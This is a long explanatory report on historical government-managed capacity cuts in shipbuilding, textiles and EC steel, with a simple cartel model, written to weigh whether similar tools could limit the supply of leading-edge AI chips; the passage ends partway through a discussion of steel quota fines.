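# Capping semiconductor output: what past state-managed cuts in steel, shipbuilding and other industries show

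## What a managed capacity cut is and why firms do not make one alone

A managed capacity cut is a reduction in what an industry can make, or does make, that a government organises, orders or permits. Governments have made such cuts in steel, shipbuilding, textiles and memory chips, mostly to rescue producers from low prices, and in ozone-destroying chemicals to protect the atmosphere. Some researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) are now considering whether such cuts could also limit the supply of chips that train and run AI models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list changing the overall pace of AI progress among the things governments could do by controlling computing hardware, though they do not all agree that it would be desirable. Whether the old tools suit this purpose depends partly on the difference between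 what a plant could make and what it does make, which capacity schemes have often blurred.

### Capacity, output and utilisation

Capacity is the most a plant or industry could produce in a period, output is what it actually produces, and the utilisation rate is output divided by capacity. The US Federal Reserve's *Capacity Utilization Explanatory Notes* define capacity as the greatest output a plant can maintain on a realistic work schedule, allowing for normal downtime and assuming enough inputs, so a record week does not count. Some slack is normal on this definition. US manufacturing ran at 78.2% of capacity on average between 1972 and 2024, and passed 90% only in wartime.

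A steelworks with four furnaces, each able to make 25,000 tonnes a year, has a capacity of 100,000 tonnes. If customers want 70,000 tonnes, utilisation is 70%. If the owner then scraps one furnace, capacity falls by a quarter, to 75,000 tonnes, but the other three furnaces run harder and output stays at 70,000. Utilisation rises to 93%, and the owner can no longer go back to 100,000 tonnes if demand returns. Scrapping a second furnace would reduce output, because the works could then make only 50,000 tonnes.

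The same arithmetic applies to world steel. Capacity reached 2.445 billion tonnes in 2025, according to EUROMETAL's *Global steel excess capacity set to reach 745 million mt by 2028*, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, puts utilisation that year at 76%. That implies output of about 1.86 billion tonnes and nearly 600 million tonnes of idle capacity. In principle, governments could scrap 500 million tonnes of capacity without reducing supply.

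### What a state can do

The most direct tool is the output quota, a limit on how much a firm or country may produce or sell in a given period. Officials usually calculate it from the firm's past output, called its reference production. A quota takes effect immediately and does not require any plant to close. The European Community used steel quotas together with minimum prices in the 1980s (Rimini, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2020, *Barriers to exit in the steel sector*).

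Closure orders and scrapping targets work on capacity instead. Under a 1978 law for depressed industries, Japan set scrapping targets for synthetic fibres of 19.5% of capacity for nylon filament and 10.5% for polyester filament. GAO's *Industrial Policy* (1982), a report by the US Congress's audit office, tracked the results. One producer told the office that the companies had scrapped only a third of the equipment and mothballed the rest, to have it ready when demand picked up. By December 1980 nylon filament capacity was 15.2% lower than two years before, and polyester filament capacity was 0.6% lower. An earlier programme for Japan's spinning mills was meant to remove 2.62 million spindles, but the number rose by 204,000.

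In a buyout, someone pays the owner to close a plant permanently. Between 1978 and 1980, associations of Japanese textile firms took out 16-year interest-free public loans, bought about 168 billion yen's worth of their members' machines and scrapped them. Most branches of the industry lost 10 to 20% of their capacity. A government can also make closure a condition of aid that firms want anyway. The European Community did something similar when it banned steel subsidies from 1986 but still allowed them for plant closures, as well as for research and for social and regional programmes.

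Capacity cuts do not last if new plants replace the old ones, so states also restrict new building. Japan barred its electric-furnace steelmakers from adding facilities while they were shedding capacity. Foreign producers can also fill the gap, so governments limit imports through tariffs or agreements with exporting countries. Officials of one Japanese textile association said scrapping had failed partly because of cheap imports that their government would not restrict. Producers or countries outside the agreement, called outsiders here, are a problem for every such scheme.

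Japan also allowed recession cartels, which were agreements among firms to restrict output or prices during a slump, exempt from competition law. Spinners formed several between 1965 and 1981. The last ran for four months, until Japan's Fair Trade Commission decided that the industry's position was improving.

### Four firms and a temptation

A small model shows why producers may need a government to arrange a cut, even if it raises prices. In the model, four equal firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make.

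Without an agreement, each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the others make. If the other three together produce R units, that output is (90 − R)/2. Since all four firms are alike, each makes 18 units. The total is 72, the price is 28, and each firm earns 18 × 18 = 324. If the four acted as one, they would choose the total output Q that maximizes their joint profit, Q × (90 − Q). That total is 45, or 11.25 each. The price would rise to 55 and each firm would earn about 506.

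| Situation | Firm A makes | Each other firm makes | Price | A earns | Each other firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 18 | 18 | 28 | 324 | 324 |
| All four cut | 11.25 | 11.25 | 55 | 506 | 506 |
| A cheats, the others comply | 28.1 | 11.25 | 38.1 | 791 | 316 |
| A cuts alone, the others adjust | 11.25 | 19.7 | 29.7 | 221 | 388 |

A firm that expects the others to comply earns the most, about 791, by making about 28 units. The three firms that comply then earn 316 each, less than they would with no agreement. The last row shows a firm that cuts output without an agreement. It makes 6.75 fewer units, its rivals raise their combined output by about 5, and it loses about a third of its profit while they gain.

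Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) sets out the standard way to escape it, which is repetition. In the example, a firm that cheats gains 285 once. If the others respond by going back to 18 units permanently, it loses 182 in every later period. A firm will comply if it values next period's profit at more than about 61% of this period's. If the others take two periods to detect the cheating, the threshold rises to 78%. So firms can sometimes sustain a cut if they are patient and can see how much the others are producing.

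Levenstein and Suslow's survey covers several studies of cartels, whose average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the studies. Cheating broke up some cartels, but the more frequent causes were the entry of new producers and failure to agree on how to divide the gains. The longest average, 10 years, was for legal Japanese export cartels with active state support. This suggests that state support helps cartels last but does not prove it, because the samples are not random and a cartel can survive on paper without much effect on prices. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a statistical study of how long cartels last, also suggests that bargaining matters. It finds that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifts were significantly less likely to break up, while those that had to punish members were more likely to.

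Firms could instead buy out a rival, since a closed plant cannot break an agreement by raising its output. Suppose one of the four firms closes and the other three compete as before. Each now makes 22.5 units and earns 506, a gain of 182. Their combined gain of 547 is easily enough to compensate the closed firm for the 324 it no longer earns. But each of the three would rather the other two paid. Total output also falls only from 72 to 67.5, about 6%, although a quarter of the producers have closed.

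Ireland's beef processors drafted a contract to cut capacity jointly. A study that the government had jointly commissioned recommended that the firms staying in the trade pay others to leave. In 2002 the ten largest processors, with about 93% of the market, formed a society to remove about 25% of processing capacity. The remaining firms would pay a levy of 2 euros a head on their traditional volume of cattle and 11 euros a head on anything above it. Firms that left would decommission their plants and keep the land out of beef processing for five years. The society argued that output would not fall because the remaining firms could meet all existing demand. In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that such an agreement restricts competition by its object, and that a crisis in the industry could matter only to a claim for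 exemption. The society dropped its claim for exemption in 2011, and the agreement remains prohibited, according to the CCPC's *Beef Industry Development Society investigation* (2011).

The most basic thing a state supplies is permission, and in Ireland official encouragement was not enough. A state can also require reluctant firms to join, inspect plants, keep out new entrants and imports, and contribute its own money. A private group of firms cannot do any of these reliably.

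### Why loss-making plants stay open

Each firm's profit of 324 in the example leaves out costs that do not vary with output. Suppose each firm also owes 400 a year on the loan that built its plant. Each now loses 76 a year. A firm that closed would still owe the 400 and would lose all of it. So all four stay open at a loss, though all four would make a profit under the joint cut. Each firm may also hope that one of the others closes first.

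Steel comes close to the pure case. Rimini and colleagues point out that steelmaking equipment lasts for decades, has few other uses and can be worth less than it costs to dismantle. Closing a plant also means paying severance and cleaning up the site. Demand is cyclical, which gives owners a reason to keep an idle furnace for the next upturn. In their plant data, a steelworks has roughly a one-in-ten chance of closing within 20 years and a one-in-four chance within 40. For the largest plants, above 2 million tonnes, the chance of closing within 30 years is about 1%.

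People in a steel town also have reasons to want the plant kept open. It is often the largest local employer, and its closure takes away wages, trade for local shops and part of the tax revenue. New York State surveyed 3,000 workers after the mass layoffs at Bethlehem Steel's Lackawanna plant in the early 1980s; three years on, 38% had found work. To avoid such losses, governments often subsidise plants instead of closing them, and Rimini and colleagues regard this support as the main barrier to exit. The state that has to enforce a cut is therefore often also keeping surplus plants open.

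### From wafer to AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. It starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. In a factory called a fab, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a circuit pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the material below, and add new material. They repeat these steps for months, building up the chip in layers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print with it. A leading-edge fab is one that runs the most advanced processes in volume. Most designers of AI chips own no fab and send their designs to a contract manufacturer, mainly Taiwan's TSMC.

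The finished wafer holds dozens of identical logic dies, the rectangles that will do the calculating. The manufacturer tests them, cuts them apart and discards the faulty ones. Meanwhile, a memory maker produces memory dies in other fabs and stacks them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic dies. Advanced packaging then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a very densely wired base. The AI chip cannot work until this step is done.

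A fab's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts, the number of wafers entering production, but chip output also depends on factors such as the share of dies that work and packaging capacity. If a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 dies, and 70% of the dies work, it produces 420,000 good dies. Raising the working share to 80% increases that to 480,000 without any extra wafers. If the share stays at 70% but the packaging plant can handle only 400,000 dies a month, the fab could cut wafer starts by almost 5% without reducing the supply of finished chips, as in the idle furnace example. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reports that shortages of optical components and circuit boards can also hold back finished chips even when the silicon is available.

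### Slump and boom

Most government-managed cuts followed a fall in demand. World orders for new ships dropped from 72.8 million gross tons in 1973 to 13.8 million in 1975, according to the GAO, and Japan later scrapped shipyards. Steel is in a similar position today. The OECD expects steel demand to grow by about 0.9% a year to 2030 and capacity utilisation to fall to 74% or less by 2028.

Leading-edge chips, by contrast, are in short supply. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply", as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. Its October sales were 59.7% higher than a year earlier, according to a November 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9, and the company warned that capacity might fall short for several more quarters. Under a cap, chipmakers would have to leave orders unfilled, whereas an owner who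 agrees to close a plant in a slump gives up something that is losing money.

Theory does not settle whether that makes a cut harder to hold. Levenstein and Suslow review one argument that the temptation to cheat is greatest in a boom. If demand in the four-firm example rises so that the price is 150 minus total output, the one-off gain from cheating rises from 285 to 689. If the boom lasts a single period, firms comply only if they value next period's profit at 79% or more of this period's, up from 61%. The counter-argument is that booms tend to persist. If demand stays high, the future profits that a cheat puts at risk grow in the same proportion as the gain from cheating, and the threshold returns to 61%.

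Spare capacity also makes cheating easier. A steelmaker in a slump can cheat quickly by restarting an idle furnace, but a fab already running at full capacity would have to build first, which takes years and is hard to hide. That would help a cap that only froze capacity at its present level. A cap set below present output would leave idle machines in every fab, with customers waiting to buy whatever they made. Legal protection for joint cuts has also tended to end when the market recovers, as when Japan's regulator let recession cartels lapse once prices rose again. The question for the historical cases is therefore how far tools that producers accepted when demand was weak would still work in an industry that cannot meet demand.

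## Shipyards bought and closed: Britain in the 1930s and Japan from 1978

British shipbuilders in the 1930s and Japanese shipbuilders from 1978 paid to close yards in their own industry. The British worked through a private company with little government involvement, while in Japan a ministry set the closure target under a special law. Orders had collapsed in both countries, so yards were already closing when these schemes began.

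### A levy to buy up British yards

In 1930 British yards could build about 3.5 million gross tons of ships a year (a gross ton measures a ship's enclosed volume), but they had far less work than that. Walter Runciman, the trade minister, told Parliament in June 1934 that no more than half of the country's building berths, the slips or docks where yards assemble ships, had been in use at any time in the previous ten years (Hansard, 1934).

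Sir James Lithgow, a Clyde shipbuilder, took a plan to buy out surplus yards to the governor of the Bank of England in April 1929. The industry set up National Shipbuilders Security Ltd early in 1930, and 47 firms took shares. The company borrowed £1 million by selling 5% bonds through a finance company linked to the Bank, and members repaid the debt through a levy of 1% on the value of the ships they built. It bought yards, dismantled them, and sold the sites under covenants that banned shipbuilding there, typically for 40 years. It bought the Dunlop, Bremner yard in March 1933, according to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry. The MP James Maxton, who said the company "exists for the destruction of capital", asked Runciman whether it paid a dividend, which it did not.

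No owner had to sell, so the company tended to get yards with little or no work. Of the eleven it bought in its second year, six had completed no merchant ships between 1927 and 1931, and one of those had never opened. Buying them reduced recorded capacity but did not change the number of ships built. This is slippage, a gap between the promised cut and the actual fall in output that arises without anyone breaking a rule.

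Because the levy was a charge on sales, it also raised the least money in a slump, when there were the most yards to buy. British merchant output fell from 1.52 million tons in 1929 to 133,000 tons in 1933, and levy income fell too. Orders picked up from 1934 and the levy raised more, but by then owners wanted higher prices for their yards.

By the end of 1937 the company had dealt with 201 berths, which could have produced about 1.06 million gross tons of merchant ships a year. That was 29% of Britain's berths in January 1930, which another of Runciman's answers in Hansard (1934) put at 684. In a 1938 review, the company calculated that the remaining yards were working at 64% of capacity and that the figure would have been 44% if the closed yards had stayed open. Both figures assume the same output. As with the idle furnace, fewer plants did the same work, which was what the members wanted,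 but the money spent would have done very little to reduce the number of ships built.

### Jarrow

The company's best-known purchase was Palmers, at Jarrow on the Tyne. Palmers could build more than 130,000 gross tons a year but completed only about 50,000 even in the good years of the late 1920s. It finished its last contract, a destroyer, in 1933. It had employed roughly 65% of the town's workers, and local officials put unemployment that year at 90%. By 1934 receivers controlled Palmers and were negotiating the sale. A demolition firm had the site by May 1935.

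Jarrow's MP had put the June 1934 question to Runciman. Another member asked whether the company could go on "without any regard to the social consequences". Runciman passed on the company's assurances that it spread purchases evenly between districts, tried to find other employers for the sites, and would lift a covenant if the nation or the industry needed the yard again. In October 1936 about 200 men marched from Jarrow to London to ask for work.

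The company defended itself by saying that it bought only yards that had already closed. This is largely fair for Palmers, which had made losses on and off since 1889 and had run out of orders before the sale. But the buyer chose to impose the covenant, which prevented any new owner from building ships at Jarrow when rearmament brought work back to British yards within a few years.

The covenants did not keep every yard closed during the war. From about 1941 a company working for the government reopened two of the purchased yards, at Low Walker on the Tyne and Southwick in Sunderland, according to the local history site Tyne Built Ships. Both closed again in 1947.

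### Japan limits hours, then closes docks

Japan's yards launched nearly 18 million gross tons in 1975, half the world total. Ships take two or three years from order to delivery, so the yards stayed busy for a while after orders collapsed. In May 1976 the OECD's shipbuilding group adopted general guidelines for reducing capacity, according to *Changes in International Environment and Transport*, by Japan's transport ministry (now MLIT). West European governments were complaining about how Japanese yards won orders, and in February 1977 Japan decided to raise its export prices by about 5%.

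At home the ministry first limited working time, telling 40 large builders to hold their operating hours to about 70% of a standard year in fiscal 1977 and 65% in fiscal 1978. A second instruction covered 45 builders and extended the limits into fiscal 1979, according to a chronology from the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity. Hours are fairly easy to inspect, but a yard that works faster can build more ships in the same time. For fiscal 1979 and 1980 the ministry limited tonnage instead, to 39% of the peak.

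The limits on hours left every dock in place, and the firms still had to pay for them. In fiscal 1977, 23 shipbuilders sought protection under company reorganisation law, according to MLIT's *Shipbuilding industry urged to improve its structure*. In May 1978 Japan passed its law for depressed industries, which also set the scrapping targets for nylon and polyester. Under this law, a ministry drew up a plan for each designated industry, and firms could then scrap plant jointly without breaking competition law.

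A public fund also guaranteed loans to the firms. The guarantees helped because lenders normally took docks and equipment as security, and an owner could not easily scrap what it had pledged. According to GAO, 14.2 billion of the 23 billion yen in guarantees the fund had made by late 1981 went to shipbuilding.

The ministry's advisory council worked out the size of the cut in July 1978. It counted in compensated tons, which adjust gross tonnage for the amount of work each type of ship requires. Japan had capacity for 9.8 million compensated tons a year in docks that could take ships of 5,000 gross tons or more. The council forecast demand of 2.5 million in 1980 and 6.4 million in 1985. It took the later figure:

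9.8 − 6.4 = 3.4 million tons of surplus, or 35% of capacity.

Matching the 1980 forecast would have meant scrapping about three-quarters of the industry. The council instead based the size of the permanent cut on the recovery it expected, and relied on temporary limits on output until then.

### Who gave up what

The 61 firms in the plan disagreed about how to share the cut. Small builders argued that large ones could withstand larger cuts. The large builders wanted equal cuts for everyone and disagreed among themselves about what to scrap. The settlement set a percentage cut for each size of firm. The GAO figures below are in thousands of compensated tons a year.

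| Builders | Capacity before | Planned cut | Capacity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 largest | 5,690 | 2,280 (40%) | 2,240 |
| 17 next largest | 2,890 | 870 (30%) | 1,040 |
| 16 medium | 790 | 210 (27%) | 250 |
| 21 others | 400 | 60 (15%) | 50 |
| All 61 | 9,770 | 3,420 (35%) | 3,580 |

The industry slightly exceeded its target, removing about 37% of capacity. The number of docks and berths fell from 138 to 88 by 1980, although the plan had taken effect only in 1979.

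The ministry set up the Designated Shipbuilding Enterprises Stabilization Association, which the two trade associations ran, to buy yards from smaller firms that wanted to leave the industry. It paid 36.8 billion yen for nine yards with a combined annual capacity of 490,000 compensated tons, or about 75,000 yen per ton. The government and private sources each provided 1 billion yen, and the association borrowed the rest from the state-owned Japan Development Bank and commercial banks. It then resold the land and equipment. To cover the remaining debt, builders paid 1.3% of the contract price of every new ship into a fund, much like the British levy.

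The seven largest firms fared worst under this arrangement. They made the deepest cuts without government help, and they had to guarantee the association's loans and help repay them. In return, they faced fewer domestic rivals. Purchases accounted for only about 14% of the capacity removed, and owners disposed of the rest themselves.

### Output limits and displaced workers

Even with a third of the docks gone, the industry expected to have too little work until the mid-1980s. The ministry's 39% limit was meant to spread that work among builders, but builders that cut output together on a ministry's advice risked breaking the Antimonopoly Law. So in August 1979 they formed a recession cartel, which the law allowed, and took over the limit from the ministry. The Fair Trade Commission let the cartel continue through fiscal 1981, and the limit rose to 51%. Ship completions had grown by 29.7%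 in 1980, so the limit probably rose because demand did.

The government also tried to raise demand for ships. It offered cheap loans to build 3 million gross tons of merchant ships over three years and brought forward the replacement of its own vessels. A joint public-private scheme paid shipowners about 1,700 yen per gross ton to scrap old ocean-going ships.

Employment in shipbuilding, its subcontractors and allied industries fell from 361,000 in 1974 to 228,000 in 1979. It fell by 53% at subcontractors and by 35% among the shipbuilders' regular workers. Large firms moved many of their own workers to other jobs. IHI, one of the seven, retired workers aged 55 to 59, retrained some to build jet engines, and lent others to a car plant. Two further laws gave workers in depressed industries and districts more generous unemployment insurance, retraining and job-hunting allowances than other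 unemployed people received. Jarrow's workers had no comparable support, and the town had no other large employer.

### The second cut and South Korea's rise

In 1982 a ministry spokesman expected shipbuilding to come off the list of depressed industries that year, but in 1983 the minister issued guidance to 33 builders to hold their yards to 74% of capacity that fiscal year and 68% the next. The trade ministry later used the same kind of informal guidance on memory chips. Japan replaced the 1978 law when it expired in mid-1983. The new law ran until 1988 and encouraged mergers and joint operations as well as scrapping, in industries such as petrochemicals and aluminium.

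Japan gave shipbuilding its own law in April 1987. According to the Nippon Foundation's chronology, the law led to a 24% cut in capacity, and the major builders were combined into eight groups by 1988. A new recession cartel limited launchings to 3 million compensated tons in 1987 and 2.4 million in 1988. The council had forecast 6.4 million for 1985, so the first cut was based on a recovery that did not last. Orders improved in 1990, and Japan repealed the law in 1992.

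None of these limits applied to South Korea. Tariffs could not protect Japanese yards, because they sold most of their ships abroad. Industry representatives told GAO in 1982 that they expected Korean capacity to grow rapidly and that their own government had done nothing about it. Builders from the two countries held their first summit that year, and their governments began regular talks in 1984, but the Nippon Foundation's chronology lists no joint limit on output.

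South Korean yards took 30.4% of world orders in 1995, against Japan's 34.9%, according to the Nippon Foundation's *Japan's Shipbuilding Industry*. The year-on-year changes it gives imply that South Korea had about 22% in 1994 and Japan about 46%. *Resilience In The Face Of Adversity*, from the trade site MarineLink, reported that South Korea's order book overtook Japan's in September 1997.

The dates only loosely support the idea that Japan lost customers to South Korea because it scrapped its docks. Japan's share of world launchings fell from 50% in 1975 to 32% in 1978, before the first scrapping plan took effect, and it still had close to half of all orders in 1994, six years after the second cut. The strong yen and South Korea's own investment probably explain more of the shift in the mid-1990s than the scrapping does. But the Japanese government had held back its yards for years while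 South Korea expanded, and it was still controlling how much they could build at that point. MarineLink describes it as relaxing those controls partly because South Korea had added so much capacity.

China later took market share from both Japan and South Korea. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024) calculate that China's share of orders rose from 14% in 2003 to 53% in 2009, while Japan's fell from 32% to 10% and South Korea's from 42% to 32%.

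### Did the state close the yards?

The Japanese cut can be read in two ways. The ministry may have organised it, with officials choosing the target, dividing it up and making firms comply. Or the plan may have formalised closures that the slump would have forced anyway. Uriu makes a related argument in *Troubled Industries*, a study of shipbuilding and several other Japanese industries. He disputes the view that officials were insulated from outside pressure, and argues that the industries themselves sought cartels and helped to write the policies.

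The employment figures support the second reading. Of the 133,000 jobs lost between 1974 and 1979, 114,000 had gone by 1978, before the scrapping plan took effect in 1979. Launchings also fell by 72% between 1974 and 1978. Japan would have built far fewer ships in 1980 than in 1975 even without a plan.

But low output does not by itself make builders close docks. The previous section's model showed why a loss-making plant can stay open, and Britain still had 684 berths in January 1930, after more than five years with at least half of them empty. The Japanese government thought the country's seven largest builders were strong enough to need no help, yet they gave up about 39% of their capacity. Any one of them seems unlikely to have done this while the other six kept their docks. Representatives of one trade association told GAO that companies complied because the ministry had the power to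 enforce its plan.

Japan's textile industry also tried joint scrapping, which went badly for years. Under a 1967 law the government planned to remove 116,000 weaving machines, but owners scrapped only 26,000. When associations later bought machines with interest-free public loans, one association put 40% of its loan money into interest-bearing accounts to help repay the loan. Some mills stored machines until business improved instead of scrapping them.

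The number of firms explains part of the difference. The shipbuilding plan covered 61 firms, while Japan had more than 100,000 textile mills and workshops in 1978, many with fewer than 20 workers. Looms are also much easier to hide than docks. But the number of firms cannot explain all of the difference, because seven companies made most of Japan's synthetic fibre, and that industry still mothballed most of its surplus equipment in the hope of an upturn. The shipbuilders' council, by contrast, had concluded that construction would never return to its old level, and owners who agreed had less reason to keep their docks.

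On balance, the slump reduced output, while the state decided which firms' docks would close and made sure they did. Neither the British nor the Japanese scheme had to hold production far below demand for long, whereas a cap on leading-edge chips would have to do so from the first day.

### Building back

Japan's cuts proved reversible. The country had about 10.5 to 11 million gross tons of capacity in the late 1990s, according to MarineLink, down from 18 million in 1975. That fall of roughly 40% is smaller than the 52% or so implied by the two official cuts together. Differing units may explain some of the gap, but yards had also learned to build more with the docks they kept. As controls loosened, the government let some yards build more ships at once, and owners planned to reactivate old docks. By 2019 Japan was building 16 million gross tons a year, nearly as much as at the 1975 peak.

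Japan's output then fell by more than 40% in five years, to about 9 million gross tons in 2024, without any scrapping scheme. The government's revival roadmap of December 2025, MLIT's *造船業再生ロードマップ*, attributes the decline to small yards, expensive steel, a shortage of workers, and competition from China and South Korea. Today's shortage of capacity therefore stems mostly from causes other than the 1980 and 1988 cuts, but the attempt to fix it shows what rebuilding takes.

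The roadmap's target is 18 million gross tons a year by 2035. The government wants about 1 trillion yen of public and private investment, including a 350 billion yen state fund spread over ten years. Automation comes first, new and larger facilities follow from 2029, and the enlarged docks and cranes are due to operate from 2032. In September 2026 the government announced its first grants, to three shipbuilding groups, towards projects worth 600 billion yen, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Announces First Tranche, $3.8B Investment in Shipbuilders*. By late October firms and the state had committed 900 billion yen, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan shipbuilders ramping up investment to double output* (2026).

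One of the projects involves a dock at Hakodate, in northern Japan, that an earthquake put out of use in 1993. The owner must first drain it to check its condition, and expects to build ships there again around 2032. The first round of closures, which shut 50 docks and berths, took about a year.

Labour may be a tighter limit than money. The yards need an estimated 12,000 more workers to reach the target, and the president of Imabari, the largest builder, has said that his yards struggle even to meet Japanese owners' replacement orders, according to The Maritime Executive's *Fertility Rate Curbs Japanese Shipbuilding Boom*. Not all the companies share the government's aims, either. The roadmap calls for merging the industry into one to three groups, but Tsuneishi, another large builder, is expanding abroad, where engineers are easier to find. *Revitalizing Japanese Shipbuilding*, a July 2026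 analysis, compares this with the 1960s, when some shipping companies refused to join a state-led reorganisation and followed their own plans.

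## Steel quotas in the European Community, 1977 to 1994

The European Community tried to manage steel across nine countries, and later twelve, whereas each of the shipbuilding schemes dealt with one country's yards. It did so although several of its governments owned mills and were paying to keep them open. The Community began with voluntary limits in 1977, made quotas compulsory in October 1980 and kept them until 1988.

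### A power that ministers had refused to use

The legal basis for the quotas was Article 58 of the 1951 *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (EUR-Lex). It let the European Commission, the Community's executive, set production quotas when a fall in demand had caused a "manifest crisis" and milder measures were not enough. The Commission needed the assent of the Council, made up of ministers from the member states. The Commission could restrict imports at the same time, and could fine a firm up to the full value of the steel it made in breach of the rules.

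Article 58 did not define a manifest crisis, which in practice left ministers to decide whether one existed. But it required a decline in demand, so nobody could have used it to limit output of a product that buyers were queuing for, as they now are for leading-edge chips.

In the late 1950s, cheap American coal and oil left European coal unsold at the pithead. The High Authority, the Commission's predecessor for coal and steel, made the first request to declare a manifest crisis, which the Council of Ministers refused on 14 May 1959. According to CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties*, France wanted different measures for each country, Germany feared a step towards a centrally controlled economy, and Italy and the Benelux countries disagreed about quotas. However, Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, count the Benelux countries among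 those that wanted help. The largest producers preferred to handle their own mines. A French request to declare a crisis in steel also failed in 1975.

### The voluntary limits

Steel demand fell from 1974, and within a year prices inside the Community had dropped by 40%. From January 1977, under what was later called the Simonet plan, each company individually promised the Commission to limit its deliveries to the tonnage the Commission suggested each quarter. In Britain, the Commission approached British Steel and seven independent producers, according to Hansard (1977).

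Steelmakers had formed a European association, Eurofer, at the end of 1976. Membership was voluntary, but the Commission would negotiate tonnages only through Eurofer, so firms had a reason to join. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, then added minimum prices, guide prices and agreements with foreign exporters. Martin (1979), in *The Davignon Plan*, described this as a definite shift from competition towards cartels. Only the coal and steel treaty allowed these measures. When Davignon backed a similar agreement among makers of synthetic fibres, the full Commission would not change the general competition rules to permit it.

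Small mills around Brescia in northern Italy refused to follow the limits, as did some French and German firms. They gave customers hidden rebates, or delivered more steel than ordered and called it an accident. The Commission fined about twenty firms in 1978 and 1979 for breaking the price rules.

A false recovery ended the voluntary system. In early 1980 some producers, especially in Germany, thought the crisis was easing, and a strike at British Steel was helping its competitors by taking British output off the market. By the third quarter demand had fallen sharply and prices had slumped. The Commission asked for deeper voluntary cuts. Most firms agreed, but some, mainly German and Italian, were reluctant, and the producers no longer trusted one another, as the industry minister Norman Tebbit told Parliament (Hansard, 1981). This was the four-firm problem from the first section, made harder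 because the producers had already seen cheating.

The Commission turned to Article 58 in October 1980. Only Germany objected, and it took three Council meetings to win it over. In exchange, Germany got a policy on phasing out steel subsidies, which other governments were paying on a much larger scale. Alter and Steinberg suggest that ministers accepted in 1980 what they had refused in 1959 because they no longer expected demand to return to its earlier level, their own rescues had been expensive and had not worked, and they could blame officials in Brussels for the closures. The treaty was also due to expire in 2002, so the powers they handed over would be temporary.

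### Working out one mill's quota

The quotas applied to every firm that made more than 6,000 tonnes a quarter. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl* (1981), written to advise the European Court of Justice before its judges ruled, sets out the formula. For each month of the coming quarter, officials took the most steel the firm had rolled in that calendar month in any of the three years to June 1980. They added the three figures to get the firm's reference production.

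Take an imaginary mill with one type of product, and suppose officials are setting its quota for the last quarter of 1980. Its past output, in thousands of tonnes, was:

| Month | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 90 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| November | 100 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| December | 80 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Quarter | 270 | 285 | 290 | 300 |

The mill's reference production is 300,000 tonnes, which is more than it made in any actual quarter. The Commission then applied a percentage cut that differed between four groups of products. If the cut is 15%, the quota is 255,000 tonnes, only 12% less than the mill made in the last quarter of 1979. Even if the mill keeps to its quota, the fall in its output is a fifth smaller than the stated cut. The Commission seems to have allowed for this, since it set the first quotas to bring the Community's crude steel output 14.2% below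 the level of a year earlier, according to Hansard (1980).

A second limit stopped a firm from selling a larger share of its output inside the Community than it had in its best twelve months. If our mill had sold 80% of its output there in those months, it could sell at most 204,000 of its 255,000 tonnes in the Community. Without this limit, mills would have stopped exporting and sold everything inside the Community, where the quotas were holding up prices.

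The usual fine was 75 ECU per excess tonne of ordinary steel and 150 ECU for special steels. (The ECU was the Community's unit of account, worth about 61 British pence in early 1983.) If the mill made 261,000 tonnes, it would owe 75 ECU on each of 6,000 excess tonnes, or 450,000 ECU. The deterrent effect depended on the mill's margin. A mill that earned 100 ECU over its running costs on each extra tonne would still gain 25 ECU per tonne after the fine, and chips earn far wider margins than steel.

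Firms could carry some unused quota into the next quarter or buy quota from each other. They could also get a higher reference figure after opening new plant, if it raised their total capacity more than 15% above the 1979 level. The Commission refused one steelmaker an increase for late 1980 because its capacity had risen by 9.35%, and granted one for early 1981, when the rise in capacity reached 16.98%. This was fair to firms that had already committed to an investment, but giving firms more quota for new plant partly defeats the purpose of a cap.

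### Inspectors, overruns and Klöckner

The European Commission recruited inspectors for the scheme. By its account, they could ask for the record of each cast of steel, daily production by shift and machine, stock books, and invoices for raw materials, electricity, gas and oxygen. The invoices were a useful check because a mill that left steel out of its production log would still have paid for the power to melt it. From the end of 1982 firms also had to declare their deliveries by country, and a year later the Commission required a production certificate with each delivery.

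One case shows how strict the system was. Lucchini, an Italian firm with three plants, overran its quota by 5,488 tonnes in early 1981, and the Commission fined it 411,600 ECU. Lucchini said a rebuilt rolling mill had reached full speed sooner than expected. It had reported the overrun itself, put most of the extra steel in storage and promised to make less later. Reischl (1983), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl*, gave it little credit for the report, because inspectors had been in the plant continually since the end of 1980. He also did not think firms could generally make up for an overrun afterwards, because the Commission would then never know how much steel to expect in a given quarter. He did suggest a lower fine, since Lucchini had cut back in the following quarter.

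By February 1983 the Commission had fined 18 companies about 45.6 million ECU for overruns up to the end of 1981, according to Hansard (1983). Klöckner, a German steelmaker, accounted for 33.4 million ECU, or 73% of the total. At a fine of 75 ECU a tonne, this implies an overrun of about 445,000 tonnes. Thyssen, a much larger German steelmaker, had exceeded a quarterly quota of 1.23 million tonnes by 3,851 tonnes, or 0.3%, according to the European Court of Justice.

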